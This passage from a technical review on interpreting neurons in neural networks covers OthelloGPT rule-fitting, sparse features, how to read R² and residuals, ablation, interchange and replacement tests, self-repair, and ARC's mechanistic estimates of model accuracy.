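One researcher tried and failed to explain how OthelloGPT's neurons compute which discs a move has flipped. Each proposed rule specified a square that was already "yours", a direction, and a number of "my" discs, from one to six, that the opponent would flip before reaching that square. The researcher assigned a neuron to a rule if, over 10,000 games, the neuron's average activation was more than 0.17 higher when the rule was true. For each move, they left the neurons whose rules applied unchanged and set all the others to their average activations. If the rules were right, the model's internal record of flipped discs should have changed much as it normally did.

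The attempt failed. The result was no better than setting every neuron to its average, except in later layers, where many neurons had a matching rule and so stayed active. The researcher had expected it to work because they had traced two individual flips to single neurons that seemed to follow such rules. They took the failure as mild evidence against the idea that single neurons carry out readable rules, but noted that they had tested only a very specific set of rules and might have made a programming mistake.

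The cut-off may also have been too loose. A neuron that averages 0.5 when a rule applies and 0.3 when it doesn't would pass, even though it is active much of the time for other reasons. The failure doesn't directly contradict the tree results, because a good tree shows that a rule predicts a neuron's activation, while this experiment tested whether the matched neurons were enough without the rest. Some of the computation may also happen outside the neurons. The same researcher found that attention heads seem to copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, and a rough model of this copying agreed with the real attention output on 82% of occupied squares. Singh and colleagues treat such mechanisms as outside their method's scope.

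### Better units, harder layers

Some neurons have several unrelated functions, so Zhang fitted trees to sparse features instead. The model was a six-layer transformer trained on a six-by-six board, and its most likely move was legal 99.62% of the time. Zhang trained sparse autoencoders on it, as well as transcoders, which are similar but learn to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input. Inserting any of these into the model changed its accuracy by at most 0.33 percentage points. Zhang therefore argues that some features lack a good rule because of the model itself, not because of poor reconstruction.

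The trees could use about 700 yes-or-no descriptors, including recent moves, the stage of the game and the number of legal moves. Zhang tried depths up to 10 and kept the shallowest tree with an F1 of at least 0.99 on validation data, or the best tree if none reached that score. The table shows the share of features above each score.

| Layer | Transcoder, above 0.99 | Transcoder, above 0.90 | Autoencoder, above 0.99 |
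|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 20.7% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% |

Near-perfect rules are common in layer 0, where a typical one is "nobody has played position 27 or position 22", but almost vanish by layer 5. At the lower threshold, the transcoder's decline stops at layer 3 and partly reverses. Most of the trees behind that recovery are deep and complex, and Zhang doesn't consider them readable, so the recovery doesn't show that the last layer is easy to understand. Even in layer 4, 74% of the features with good trees needed between five and ten questions, more than Singh and colleagues allowed.

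These F1 scores may overstate how well the rules fit, because Zhang sampled equal numbers of active and inactive positions for each feature. In layer 0, the average feature is active on only about 2.5% of moves, so a tree with an F1 of 0.99 on a balanced sample might have an F1 of about 0.83 over all moves.

Zhang compares these scores with an R² of about 0.8 for Singh and colleagues' trees, and suggests that sparse features allow much better fits than neurons. But the two projects used different networks, descriptors and tree depths, and an F1 for firing can't be compared directly with an R² for activation. Isolating the benefit of sparse features would require fitting the same trees to the neurons of Zhang's model.

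A poor fit can mean that the tree is too simple or that the descriptors are the wrong ones. To tell these apart, Zhang also trained random forests, which combine the predictions of 100 trees, on the same descriptors. If a forest succeeds where a single tree fails, the descriptors contain the necessary information. If both fail, they probably don't. With an F1 of 0.9 as the pass mark, the results were:

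| Outcome | Transcoder features | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Tree and forest both pass | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| Only the forest passes | 13.3% | 7.7% |
| Neither passes | 13.1% | 20.0% |

Zhang concludes that missing descriptors are the main obstacle. The autoencoder figures support this, but for transcoders the two kinds of failure are equally common. A forest can also fail for other reasons, such as having few active examples to learn from, so even the 20% may overstate the problem.

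A well-chosen descriptor can greatly shorten a rule. In the column 3 example, the descriptor "a move to C3 would trap one or two discs in this column" replaces the six-leaf tree with a single question and has an R² of 0.97, the same as the longest rule. The neuron is no simpler, because the conditions are now in the descriptor's definition. An Othello player, who already has the concept of a legal move, will find the short version clearer, but someone who doesn't know the game still needs all the conditions. A penalty on leaves doesn't count the conditions inside a descriptor, so rule lengths are comparable only between neurons explained with the same descriptors.

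## Reading an imperfect fit

Most explanations of neurons get intermediate scores. An R² of 0.7 might mean that the rule needs a small correction or that the neuron has a second function nobody has noticed. To tell which, researchers have to look at the residuals, the differences between the real activations and the predicted ones.

### Why the gap is not noise

An artificial neuron gives the same activation whenever it receives the same input under the same settings, and changing the settings introduces only small rounding differences. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) varied how many texts a model processed at once. With 32-bit numbers, at least 99.9% of the internal lists of numbers that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B produced at the end of a prompt stayed exactly the same. With the less precise bfloat16 format, these lists typically shifted by about 1%. A 1% error is only 0.0001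 when squared, so rounding can't account for the 30% of the variance that an R² of 0.7 leaves unexplained.

Biological neurons are much less consistent. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (Cadena, Willeke and colleagues, 2024) found that the image shown accounted for only about 31% of the variance in neurons' responses in one macaque visual area and 32% in another. Neuroscientists therefore often score a model only on the variance that the image can explain. In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues, 2025), the full model predicted 73% of this explainable variance in mice.

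If an exact rule fails to predict part of an artificial neuron's activation, that part depends on something else in the input, possibly text many tokens earlier. If a language model made the predictions from a phrase, its mistakes also add to the residuals, so it is worth trying another simulator first. Researchers should also compare residuals on fixed text, because generated text can vary. When Khatri's models wrote their own text in bfloat16, changing the number of texts processed at once caused 25% of the texts to differ by the twentieth token.

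### What R² means as an error

R² is based on squared errors, which makes a fit sound closer than it is. The typical (root-mean-square) error is the standard deviation of the neuron's activations times √(1 − R²).

| R² | Correlation, with predictions scaled to fit | Typical error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
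| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.10 |

Always guessing a neuron's average activation gives a root-mean-square error of one standard deviation. A rule with an R² of 0.7 reduces that error by only 45%, and raising R² to 0.95 more than halves the remaining error.

### Two neurons with the same score

The typical error can still mislead when a neuron rarely fires. For example, two invented neurons each fire on 100 of 10,000 inputs. Each has a rule that picks out certain inputs and predicts an activation of 1 on those and 0 on the rest.

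| | Neuron D | Neuron E |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | city names | words of praise |
| Activation when it fires | always 1 | 0.35 on 50 inputs, 1.65 on 50 |
| Firings the rule picks out | 70 | 100 |
| Sum of squared errors | 30 | 42.25 |
| Sum of squared differences from the average | 99 | 141.25 |
| R² | 0.697 | 0.701 |

The rules for neurons D and E both have a typical error of 0.55 standard deviations, but neither rule is off by that amount on any input. Neuron D's rule is exactly right on 9,970 inputs and wrong by ten standard deviations on the other 30. Neuron E's activations average 1 when it fires, with a standard deviation of 0.65.

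Suppose those 30 inputs are all airport codes, such as LHR. Neuron D's rule then needs the clause "OR an airport code", which would raise R² to 1. A clause that covered only 20 of the 30 would raise it to 0.90. Adjusting the predicted strength wouldn't help, because that strength is already right wherever the rule predicts firing.

Neuron E has the opposite problem. Its rule already covers every firing, so extending it to other inputs would only add errors. It needs a graded rule, such as one that predicts 0.35 for mild praise ("decent") and 1.65 for strong praise ("magnificent"). If its firing strengths varied more smoothly and a graded rule captured three quarters of that variation, R² would be 0.93.

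Recall is 0.7 for D and 1 for E, which is enough to tell the two neurons apart. Real neurons often have both problems, and finding out which one dominates requires looking more closely at the errors. The steps below start with the one that takes the least work.

### Sort the errors by size

One way to read an imperfect fit is to list the inputs from the largest residual to the smallest, divide them into three groups (missed firings, false alarms, and firings predicted at the wrong strength), and add up the squared errors in each group. For the invented Othello neuron that responds to moves in column 3, the 40 missed firings account for more than 85% of the three-question rule's squared error, so the first thing to fix is which positions the rule covers.

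False alarms can suggest a narrower rule. In the audit by Huang and colleagues, a neuron with the explanation "years, specifically four-digit years" fired on 1959 but not on 2003. The neuron might respond only to twentieth-century years, or the surrounding sentence might matter. Testing every year from 1900 to 2020 in the same few sentences would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Look for a second trigger

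If the missed firings share a subject, the neuron probably has a second trigger, which is common. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) reports that neurons in a random sample of 50 from Claude 3 Sonnet typically activated in several unrelated contexts.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) looks for such triggers by taking 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorting them into five groups by meaning, and having a language model label each group. For one GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had marked as possibly responding to a single concept, the labels included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

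A method that gives each neuron five labels also has five chances to succeed. On GPT-2 XL, the best of a neuron's five labels had an average AUC of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. But when the researchers gave neurons labels taken at random from other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. The average across all five labels was 0.65 for the real labels and 0.52 for the random ones. A neuron's best label therefore usually describes something real, but the other four deserve less confidence.

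NeuronScope, the method of Liu and colleagues, splits a broad description into single conditions and groups those with similar meanings, so the number of triggers varies by neuron. Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B averaged 4.5 to 5.5 triggers, depending on the layer, and those in two smaller models averaged 2.2 to 2.5.

Even after NeuronScope rewrote the explanations to improve their scores, the average correlation in layer 5 of Llama was only 0.51. For a neuron with that correlation, R² is at most 0.26 and the typical error is at least 0.86 standard deviations. The paper gives no figure for the benefit of splitting, because its numerical comparison tests only the rewriting. It compares NeuronScope with single descriptions only through example text. Measuring the benefit would require predicting the same activations once from the full list of triggers and once from a single description.

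The examples also show why each proposed trigger needs its own test. One Llama neuron has three proposed triggers: the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and any town in the world. Rolla is a university town in Missouri, so each trigger is a special case of the next. If the activation rises from ordinary towns to towns known for something to Rolla, this neuron is like neuron E, and one graded rule would describe it better than three separate triggers.

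For another neuron, the final list includes code with misplaced or empty double braces. The researchers had put double braces around the active tokens in the excerpts, so this item probably describes their markings. The list also omits words such as "calculate" and "compute", which the original description mentioned. New texts that each contain only one proposed trigger would expose both kinds of mistake.

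### Test the low activations

A rule based on a neuron's strongest activations may fail on its weaker ones, which can matter more in total. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each neuron of the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on 50,000 images. They then calculated how much of a neuron's total effect came from the images that activated it most.

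| Images with the highest activations | Share of the neuron's effect |
|---|---|
| top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| top 2% | 10.2% |
| top 10% | 31.4% |
| top 50% | 77.5% |

Images in the top 0.2% each matter more than seven times as much as an average image, but they are too few to account for much of the total. Some popular methods base their explanations on 100 images or fewer. The figures may somewhat overstate the importance of weak activations, because the total includes many small changes in loss that don't alter the classifier's answer. Zero may also be an unusual value for some of these neurons.

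The inputs that activate a neuron weakly can be unrelated to those that activate it strongly. Neuron 136 in the last group of layers responds to snow and skiing when its activation is high and to dog-like animals when it is lower. Methods that used only the top images missed the dogs. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) builds on this pattern by calculating the mean and standard deviation of a neuron's activations for each concept and assigning the concept a range of activations instead of the whole neuron. A researcher can check for weaker responses to other concepts by dividing a neuron's activations into ranges and looking at a random sample of inputs from each.

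Oikarinen and Weng's solution is to explain a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. One of their explanations is

2.45 × crustacean + 1.30 × wind instrument + 0.47

where each concept stands for the probability that the image contains it. The prediction is 2.92 for an image that certainly shows a lobster, 1.77 for one that certainly shows a flute, and 0.47 for one with neither. This form can correct both kinds of error, since it can add a trigger and give each trigger its own strength. It does not capture differences in strength within a concept, because a magnificent lobster and an ordinary one both have a probability near 1.

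To keep the sums short, the method adds a concept only if it raises the correlation on separate images by more than 0.02, and it stops at ten concepts. The explanations for ResNet-50 averaged between four and five concepts. In the last group of layers, their average correlation with the real activations was 0.38, about twice the best earlier method's 0.19. At a correlation of 0.38, R² is at most 0.14, so most of the variance remains unexplained.

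Oikarinen and Weng give three possible reasons for these low scores: the neurons have no simple explanation, the explanations are not good enough, or the simulator is poor. They believe the first is a large part of the problem. The simulator also matters, since replacing it with an older model lowered the average correlation from 0.38 to 0.30 when the explanations stayed the same.

### Test subsets of the inputs

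A rule can work well on one kind of input and badly on another, and an average fit can hide the difference. Suppose two thirds of a neuron's variance comes from prose and one third from computer code, and the neuron has the same average activation on both. If R² is 0.95 on prose and 0.2 on code, it is 0.7 overall. A researcher who reports only the 0.7 leaves out that the rule is a good explanation for prose and a poor one for code.

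Singh and colleagues found that their results for OthelloGPT differed between parts of the board. They ablated neurons whose rules matched one pattern that makes a given move legal, and counted how often the model's probability for that move fell below 1% of its original value. Across all 60 playable squares, this happened about four times as often when the move depended on that pattern as when it depended on another. Excluding the 12 squares around the centre raised the ratio to about ten. They suspect that the central squares share more of the model's mechanisms.

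R² can also be lower in a subset just because the neuron's activations vary less there, so it helps to compare the size of the errors as well. Anyone who tries enough subsets will find one with a low R² by chance, so a suspicious subset needs a second test on new inputs.

### Check the vocabulary

If the errors still have no visible pattern, the explanation may lack the right term, as with the Othello features that even a random forest could not predict from the available descriptors. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes such a case. The researchers were testing whether properties of the current token could explain a neuron's activations when they found a neuron that seemed to depend entirely on the previous token, such as whether it contained a comma. They shifted their labels by one token, so that the same properties described the previous token, and repeated the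 tests. They then found many more neurons of this kind.

A larger vocabulary doesn't always produce better explanations. Oikarinen and Weng's explanations had an average correlation of 0.34 when limited to the 1,000 class names the classifier was trained on, and 0.38 with a chosen list of 8,438 concepts. With 20,000 common English words, the average was 0.36, perhaps because that list was noisier and lacked some precise terms.

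An odd combination of concepts may also mean that the right concept was missing from the list. Two older methods labelled the crustacean and wind instrument neuron "hand" and "human hands", and people in photographs often hold both lobsters and flutes. But when Oikarinen and Weng fitted this neuron with the longer list, which should have included "hand", the explanation was still seafood, crustaceans and wind instruments. So the neuron may have two triggers, unless the model that labelled the images was bad at recognizing hands.

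### Where to set the cutoff

Researchers who sort thousands of neurons need a threshold for counting a neuron as explained. OpenAI highlighted explanations with a correlation of at least 0.8. Singh and colleagues used an R² of 0.7 to choose which neurons to replace with their trees, and reported how many passed 0.8 and 0.9.

These cutoffs are conventions, and they aren't interchangeable. A correlation of 0.82 passes OpenAI's cutoff but corresponds to an R² of at most 0.67, which fails Singh and colleagues' cutoff. Neuron E passes at 0.7 and neuron D narrowly fails, though the difference of 0.004 is meaningless. Reporting the count at several cutoffs, as Singh and colleagues did, lets readers see how much the count depends on the cutoff.

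A cutoff also ignores what the explanation is for. Neuron E's rule gives exactly the right answer for how often the neuron fires, while neuron D's gives an answer that is 30% too low. But E's rule is no help in finding out whether the model distinguishes mild praise from strong praise. Other uses need a closer fit than either rule provides. For example, if two neurons share a rule that has an R² of 0.7 for each, the rule predicts that their activations are always equal. It therefore leaves out any difference between them, which a later layer may rely on.

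### Whether to accept a partial explanation

One reason to accept a partial explanation is that people can learn more from a simple account than from an accurate but complicated one. Du and colleagues argue this about models of biological neurons. They replaced their full model of the mouse visual cortex with a much smaller model for each neuron, and the share of explainable variance it predicted fell only from 73% to 71%. They could then trace where in the small models the response to a texture became independent of the particular image. A partial explanation can also help researchers decide what to test next. Huang and colleagues accept that the GPT-4 explanations they criticised are useful for exploring hypotheses. If Oikarinen and Weng are right that many neurons have no simple explanation, insisting on a near-perfect fit would leave those neurons with no short description.

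The argument against relying on an imperfect rule is that its errors are systematic. Neuron D's rule is wrong on only 0.3% of inputs, but those include every airport code on which the neuron fires. Someone who used the rule to study a travel assistant could be wrong much more than 0.3% of the time. Huang and colleagues consider it risky to use explanations with an F1 of around 0.6 in further tasks. Oikarinen and Weng also warn that explanations can give an illusion of understanding.

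The objection is strongest when the explanation doesn't mention what it fails to cover. "Fires on city names" is misleading as a full account of neuron D. "City names account for 70% of its firings, and we have not identified the rest" is accurate even before anyone notices the airport codes, and users can see from it that they shouldn't assume the neuron is inactive elsewhere.

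## Putting the rule in the neuron's place

A rule can predict a neuron's activations perfectly even if the model makes no use of the neuron. Fit scores such as R² also penalise an error by its size, but its effect on the output depends on what later layers do with the activation. A small error may therefore change the answer when a large one doesn't. To measure the effect, researchers replace the neuron's real activation with another value and see what happens to the output.

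### Ablation with a matched control

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) points out that ablation identifies the neurons a model relies on but doesn't show whether their explanations are right. Ablation tests an explanation when the explanation predicts which inputs the ablation should affect and which it shouldn't.

Singh and colleagues ran such a test in their OthelloGPT ablations, which gave clearer results away from the centre of the board. For each square, they chose two patterns that each make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. Both patterns were equally far from the centre, and they randomly picked one as the target and the other as the control. They used their fitted trees to find the neurons whose rules were true for the target pattern. They then set those neurons to zero in two sets of positions from 500 games, one with only the target pattern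 and one with only the control. If the rules describe what the neurons do, the move's probability should fall much more in the first set.

These are the results for the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 area. A logit is the score that the model converts into a probability.

| After ablation | Target pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's logit | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Average fall in the move's probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
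| Move below 10% of its original probability | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Move below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Move below 1% | 7.7% | 0.76% |
| Legal-move accuracy | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed because a legal move can lose most of its probability without causing an error. If a position has ten legal moves, OthelloGPT gives each a probability of about 0.1 and every illegal move almost none. It counts as correct as long as its ten highest-ranked squares are all legal. In one case, the logit for D1 fell from 8.56 to 4.05. If the other logits stayed the same, D1 kept only about 1% of its original odds, but it still ranked above the illegal squares, whose logits were around 2.19.

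The 7.7% looks small partly because the threshold is strict. If the other logits don't change, a move's logit has to fall by at least 4.6 for its probability to drop below 1% of the original. But in about two thirds of positions, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so the model usually had other ways to recognise it. Singh and colleagues conclude that they haven't found all the mechanisms. The experiment is good evidence that these neurons help the model recognise the target pattern, but it doesn't show that they are the main way it does so. The neurons also contribute to other moves, since control moves lost half as much probability as target moves.

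The size of an ablation's effect also depends on the replacement value, and zero is an arbitrary choice, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the options on one scale. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on a matching false one, so the midpoint is 4. The dose of a replacement value v is its distance from the midpoint, divided by half the difference between the two activations:

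λ = (v − 4) / 2

The original activation has a dose of 1, and the false statement's activation has a dose of −1. At the midpoint, where the dose is 0, the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false. If the neuron's average activation is 3, mean ablation has a dose of −0.5. Zero ablation has a dose of −2, which pushes the neuron well past its value for a false statement. Mean ablation and zero ablation of this neuron are therefore experiments of very different strengths.

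Researchers can also write a rule that predicts the effect of ablating a neuron, rather than its activation. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) does this with a method called MechaRule. On arithmetic questions, MechaRule fixes one unit's activation at its average, records which correct answers become wrong, and looks for a rule that predicts which questions are affected. The rule might use a condition such as "the result is between 175 and 200". It can differ from a rule for firing, because a unit may fire on many questions while ablating it changes the answer to only a few.

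Across six combinations of model and task, MechaRule found 1,749 influential units. For 399 of them, or 23%, it found a rule whose predictions on new cases correlated at 0.70 or higher with the real changes. Sovrano and colleagues define a unit as one entry in an MLP block's output, which mixes contributions from many neurons. The 23% therefore doesn't apply to individual neurons, but the same procedure would work on them.

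### Swapping in another input's activation

The swap that Huang and colleagues propose, called an interchange intervention, keeps the neuron active and changes only the information it carries. For a neuron explained as "years", it has four steps:

1. Give the model "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Give the model "The year after 2023 is", but overwrite the neuron's activation with the recorded one. Let the rest of the model run as usual.
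3. Check the answer. If the model gets the year from this neuron, it should output 2001. If it still outputs 2024, it doesn't depend on this neuron for the year.
4. Repeat with other pairs of prompts and report the share that give the expected answer.

The model must be able to solve the task, and the neuron's activation must differ between the two prompts. Neuron B in this report's first table has an activation of about 5 for every year from 2000 to 2003. It would fail this test on any two of those years, even if the model used it to recognise the early 2000s.

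The year prompt is only an illustration. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, comparing two years, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. They swapped between 1% and 100% of the neurons they were testing. They chose which neurons to swap by how confidently GPT-4's explanations linked them to the concept, by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words in the prompts, or at random.

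On most tasks, swapping the neurons chosen by explanation had about as much effect as swapping random ones, so the explanations would be little help to someone trying to edit the model's information about capitals. Explanations about numbers did better than chance, but still far worse than choosing neurons by their activations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the relevant words accounted for 80% of the effect, so the swaps could detect neurons that mattered, but the explanations failed to identify them.

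The explanations may still accurately describe when neurons fire. A neuron labelled "numbers" might also matter for a task nobody tried. Huang and colleagues accept that possibility, but argue that every failed task weakens the case that the explanation has any bearing on the model's behaviour.

### Running the model on predicted activations

A replacement test uses the explanation's own predictions, while a swap inserts a real activation. Atkinson and Feucht call the replacement test the gold standard for scoring explanations.

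OthelloGPT kept its accuracy when Singh and colleagues replaced neurons with rules in the first few layers and, separately, in the last few. They left out layer 7, which seems to clean up the output and doesn't follow simple rules. The output probabilities also changed little, which is stronger evidence because a move's probability can fall a long way without affecting accuracy. Removing the neurons or fixing them at their averages did the most damage in layers 5 and 6, so the test is most informative there. Neurons that the trees fitted poorly kept their real activations, so the test doesn't show whether rules could replace them.

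English explanations have done much worse. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) replaced one MLP block of Pythia-160M with a transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of which are active on any token. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature. Llama 3 8B then used the explanation and a passage of text to predict, on a scale from 0 to 9, how strongly the feature should activate on the last token. The researchers replaced the real activations with these predictions and measured how well Pythia predicted the next token. As a baseline, they set the block's output to zero.

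With every feature replaced, Pythia did about as badly as with the block's output set to zero. Its error matched that of a version of Pythia only 10–15% of the way through training. The transcoder caused part of this drop in performance, because even with its real activations the model was only as good as a version 25% of the way through training.

Most of the remaining damage came from features that the explanations wrongly predicted to be active. If the predictions were correct for 99% of inactive features, the other 1% would still add about 327 false activations per token to the 32 real ones, so at most 9% of the features predicted to be active would really be active. The predictions were correct for only 80% of inactive features, which produced more than 6,500 false activations per token.

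The researchers reduced this problem by rescaling each feature's predictions to match how often and how strongly it really activates. For a feature active on 1% of tokens, only the highest 1% of predictions stay above zero. Without this step, Pythia did about as badly as a model that had barely begun training, but the step also removed many correct predictions.

The explanations may not be the only cause of the failure. When Paulo and Belrose rescaled the predictions using the activations on the test prompts, the explanations beat the zero baseline. A stronger simulator might also have helped, since a similar Llama model did much worse than Jev when both predicted activations from the same explanations. Still, the experiment shows that an explanation can be useful for one feature but too imprecise to replace it when thousands of others are replaced too.

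More detailed explanations make better replacements for neurons. Oikarinen and Weng fitted weighted sums of concepts to neurons in image classifiers, and these had ablation scores more than three times as high as those of earlier explanations.

### When a description can stand in for a component

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) set out four conditions, which they call axioms, for a valid description of a network. They divide the network and the description into matching sequences of components and compare the two in four ways.

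| | One component at a time | All components up to a given point |
|---|---|---|
| Do the intermediate values match? | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| Does the network's output survive the replacement? | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

Each condition has an error rate, ε, the share of inputs on which it fails. The right-hand column is necessary because errors can build up. If three components each introduce an error on a different 5% of inputs, the description as a whole is wrong on 15%.

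Palumbo and colleagues applied these conditions to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula has a solution. For example, "(A or B) and (B or not C)" has one, because it is true when A and B are true and C is false. Each formula had ten clauses like "(A or B)" and up to five variables, so there were at most 32 combinations of true and false to check. The model classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly. By their account, the first half of the model identifies the clauses, and then 34 neurons each check certain combinations. If any of these neurons is on, the model answers that the formula has a solution.

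They described the neurons in two ways. The simpler one lists combinations for each neuron and predicts that the neuron is on if any of them solves the formula. The other uses a decision tree for each neuron, which can also represent combinations that turn the neuron off. The percentages below are upper limits of 95% confidence intervals.

| | Decision trees | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas with at least one neuron wrongly predicted | 18.2% | 30.9% |
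| Answers that changed after replacement | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Answers that changed without amplification | 24.9% | 13.5% |

The trees predicted the neurons better, but the lists were better replacements. This is probably because the answer depends only on whether any neuron is on, so a list can be wrong about one neuron without changing the answer. If a formula has no solution, no list can turn a neuron on, because none of the listed combinations will solve it. The lists may therefore be solving the problem correctly instead of copying the neurons. They changed at most 0.3% of the model's answers, which is close to the 0.24% that the model gets wrong, so many of the changes could be corrections. Someone who ran only the replacement test would have chosen the less accurate description of the neurons.

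The last row of the table concerns the activation used for "on". The trees and lists predict only "on" or "off", so the researchers had to choose this value separately. They chose 2, although they counted a neuron as on from 0.5 up. Without this amplification, both replacements did much worse. Anyone who replaces a neuron with a yes-or-no rule should therefore report the values they used and try others.

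A description can also match the intermediate values and still be an imperfect replacement. On the test formulas, the clauses that Palumbo and colleagues read from the first half of the model were always correct. But when they replaced that half's output with a standard version of each clause, up to 4.2% of the final answers changed. The real output contained details that affected the model's answers but are missing from a list of clauses.

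### Errors that other neurons hide

A bad rule can pass a replacement test because another neuron makes up for its error. Suppose a model answers "yes" when the activations of two neurons add up to more than 3, and both are 5 on a certain input. A bad rule predicts 0 for the first neuron. Replacing the neuron's activation with this prediction lowers the total from 10 to 5, which is still more than 3, so the answer stays the same. To expose the mistake, the researcher can ablate the second neuron first. The model then answers "yes" with the first neuron's real activation but not with the rule's prediction.

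When many units carry the same feature, *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) recommends removing it from all of them at once.

Errors can also cancel out. If one neuron raises a score by 5 and another lowers it by 5, replacing both with rules that predict 0 leaves the score unchanged. Replacing either neuron alone would reveal the error. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits a model's weights into components, rules out such coincidences by requiring any set of components that includes all the important ones to reproduce the model's output. The method checks this by weakening the unimportant components by random amounts. A researcher could test rules for neurons similarly, by replacing some neurons and ablating others at random.

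Shilov and colleagues removed most of the possible backups when they studied the six neurons that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". In the six layers that contain these neurons, they kept only 10 of the 86,016 neurons: these six and four others that are important on many kinds of text. The median KL divergence between the original and new next-token probabilities was only 0.053, where zero means no change, compared with 4.99 when they removed just the six. The reduced model would test a rule for these neurons much more strictly, because few other neurons in those layers could make up for the rule's mistakes.

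Later layers could still compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablate one attention layer, another can make up for part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single attention heads. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied so much between tokens that researchers can't correct for it with a fixed factor. Perhaps 30% of it came from a step in which the model divides its running list of numbers by a measure of how large they are. Removing one contribution usually lowers that measure, so the step makes the other contributions larger.

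Ahmad and colleagues argue that such compensation isn't a special response to damage. They studied how four language models judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict, while some later components pushed against them. When the researchers weakened the main neurons' signal, this opposition weakened in proportion. So if a rule slightly underestimates one of the main neurons, the opposition should also weaken slightly and offset part of the error. Of the 68 components that responded reliably, 52 opposed the main neurons, but 16 reinforced them, so some errors could instead grow.

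### Errors that appear on new data

A replacement can match the model on familiar inputs but differ from it on others. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed this for attention heads in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers to close brackets in the right order, using 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They simplified the lists of numbers that the second layer's attention compares, keeping as few as four dimensions. On familiar arrangements of brackets, the simplified model made the same predictions as the original almost 100% of the time. On new arrangements, the simplified model often disagreed with the original, which was still nearly perfect.

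Another simplification, which made each position attend only to the earlier position with the highest score, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original well except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version slightly more often. A researcher who trusted a simplified version would have underestimated or overestimated how well the model handles new inputs, depending on the simplification.

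The problem also appeared in models trained on Java code, where simplified attention matched the original less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was widest when the model had to do something precise. For one head that seems to copy earlier words, the simplified version matched the original's predictions for repeated words 75% of the time in Java, but as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language.

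Rules for neurons could fail in the same way, because the data used to fit a rule determine which distinctions it makes. For example, the minimum leaf size for the OthelloGPT trees prevents a very rare pattern from having its own leaf. More varied data may help, but Friedman and colleagues warn that a simplification can still drop a feature that accounts for little of the variation, even if the model needs that feature on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers could repeat the OthelloGPT replacement test on positions that random play rarely produces.

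## Explaining a model's accuracy with approximate rules

When researchers replace neurons with rules, they still have to run the model on test inputs and count its correct answers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, thinks someone who has explained a model should be able to work out how often it is right without using a test set. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of very small networks for trying this. ARC has succeeded on the smallest of them but not on one with 432 parameters, even though several of that network's neurons follow simple formulas.

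### Deducing accuracy from the weights

ARC calls the required figure a mechanistic estimate, because it follows from the model's weights and structure. The usual alternative is sampling, or running the model on random inputs and assuming that the rest are similar. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) compares the two on a model that has 2ⁿ possible inputs. A rough analysis suggests that the model's average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling then gives an estimate of 1, while the mechanistic estimate rises only to 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the analysis connects those 100 inputs to the others. The mechanistic estimate can reach 1 only if someone finds a reason in the model's structure to expect the same output on the other inputs.

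Mechanistic estimates can be crude. For example, if a model picks one of ten positions and nobody has analysed it, 10% is a reasonable estimate of its accuracy. ARC therefore grades estimates in two ways.

One measure is the squared error for a given amount of computation, with sampling as the benchmark. If a model's true accuracy is p, an estimate from N random inputs has an average squared error of

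p(1 − p) / N

Estimating an accuracy of 95.3% from 10,000 random inputs gives an expected squared error of about 0.0000045, or a typical error of 0.2 percentage points. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation, provided it has the right information about the model's structure.

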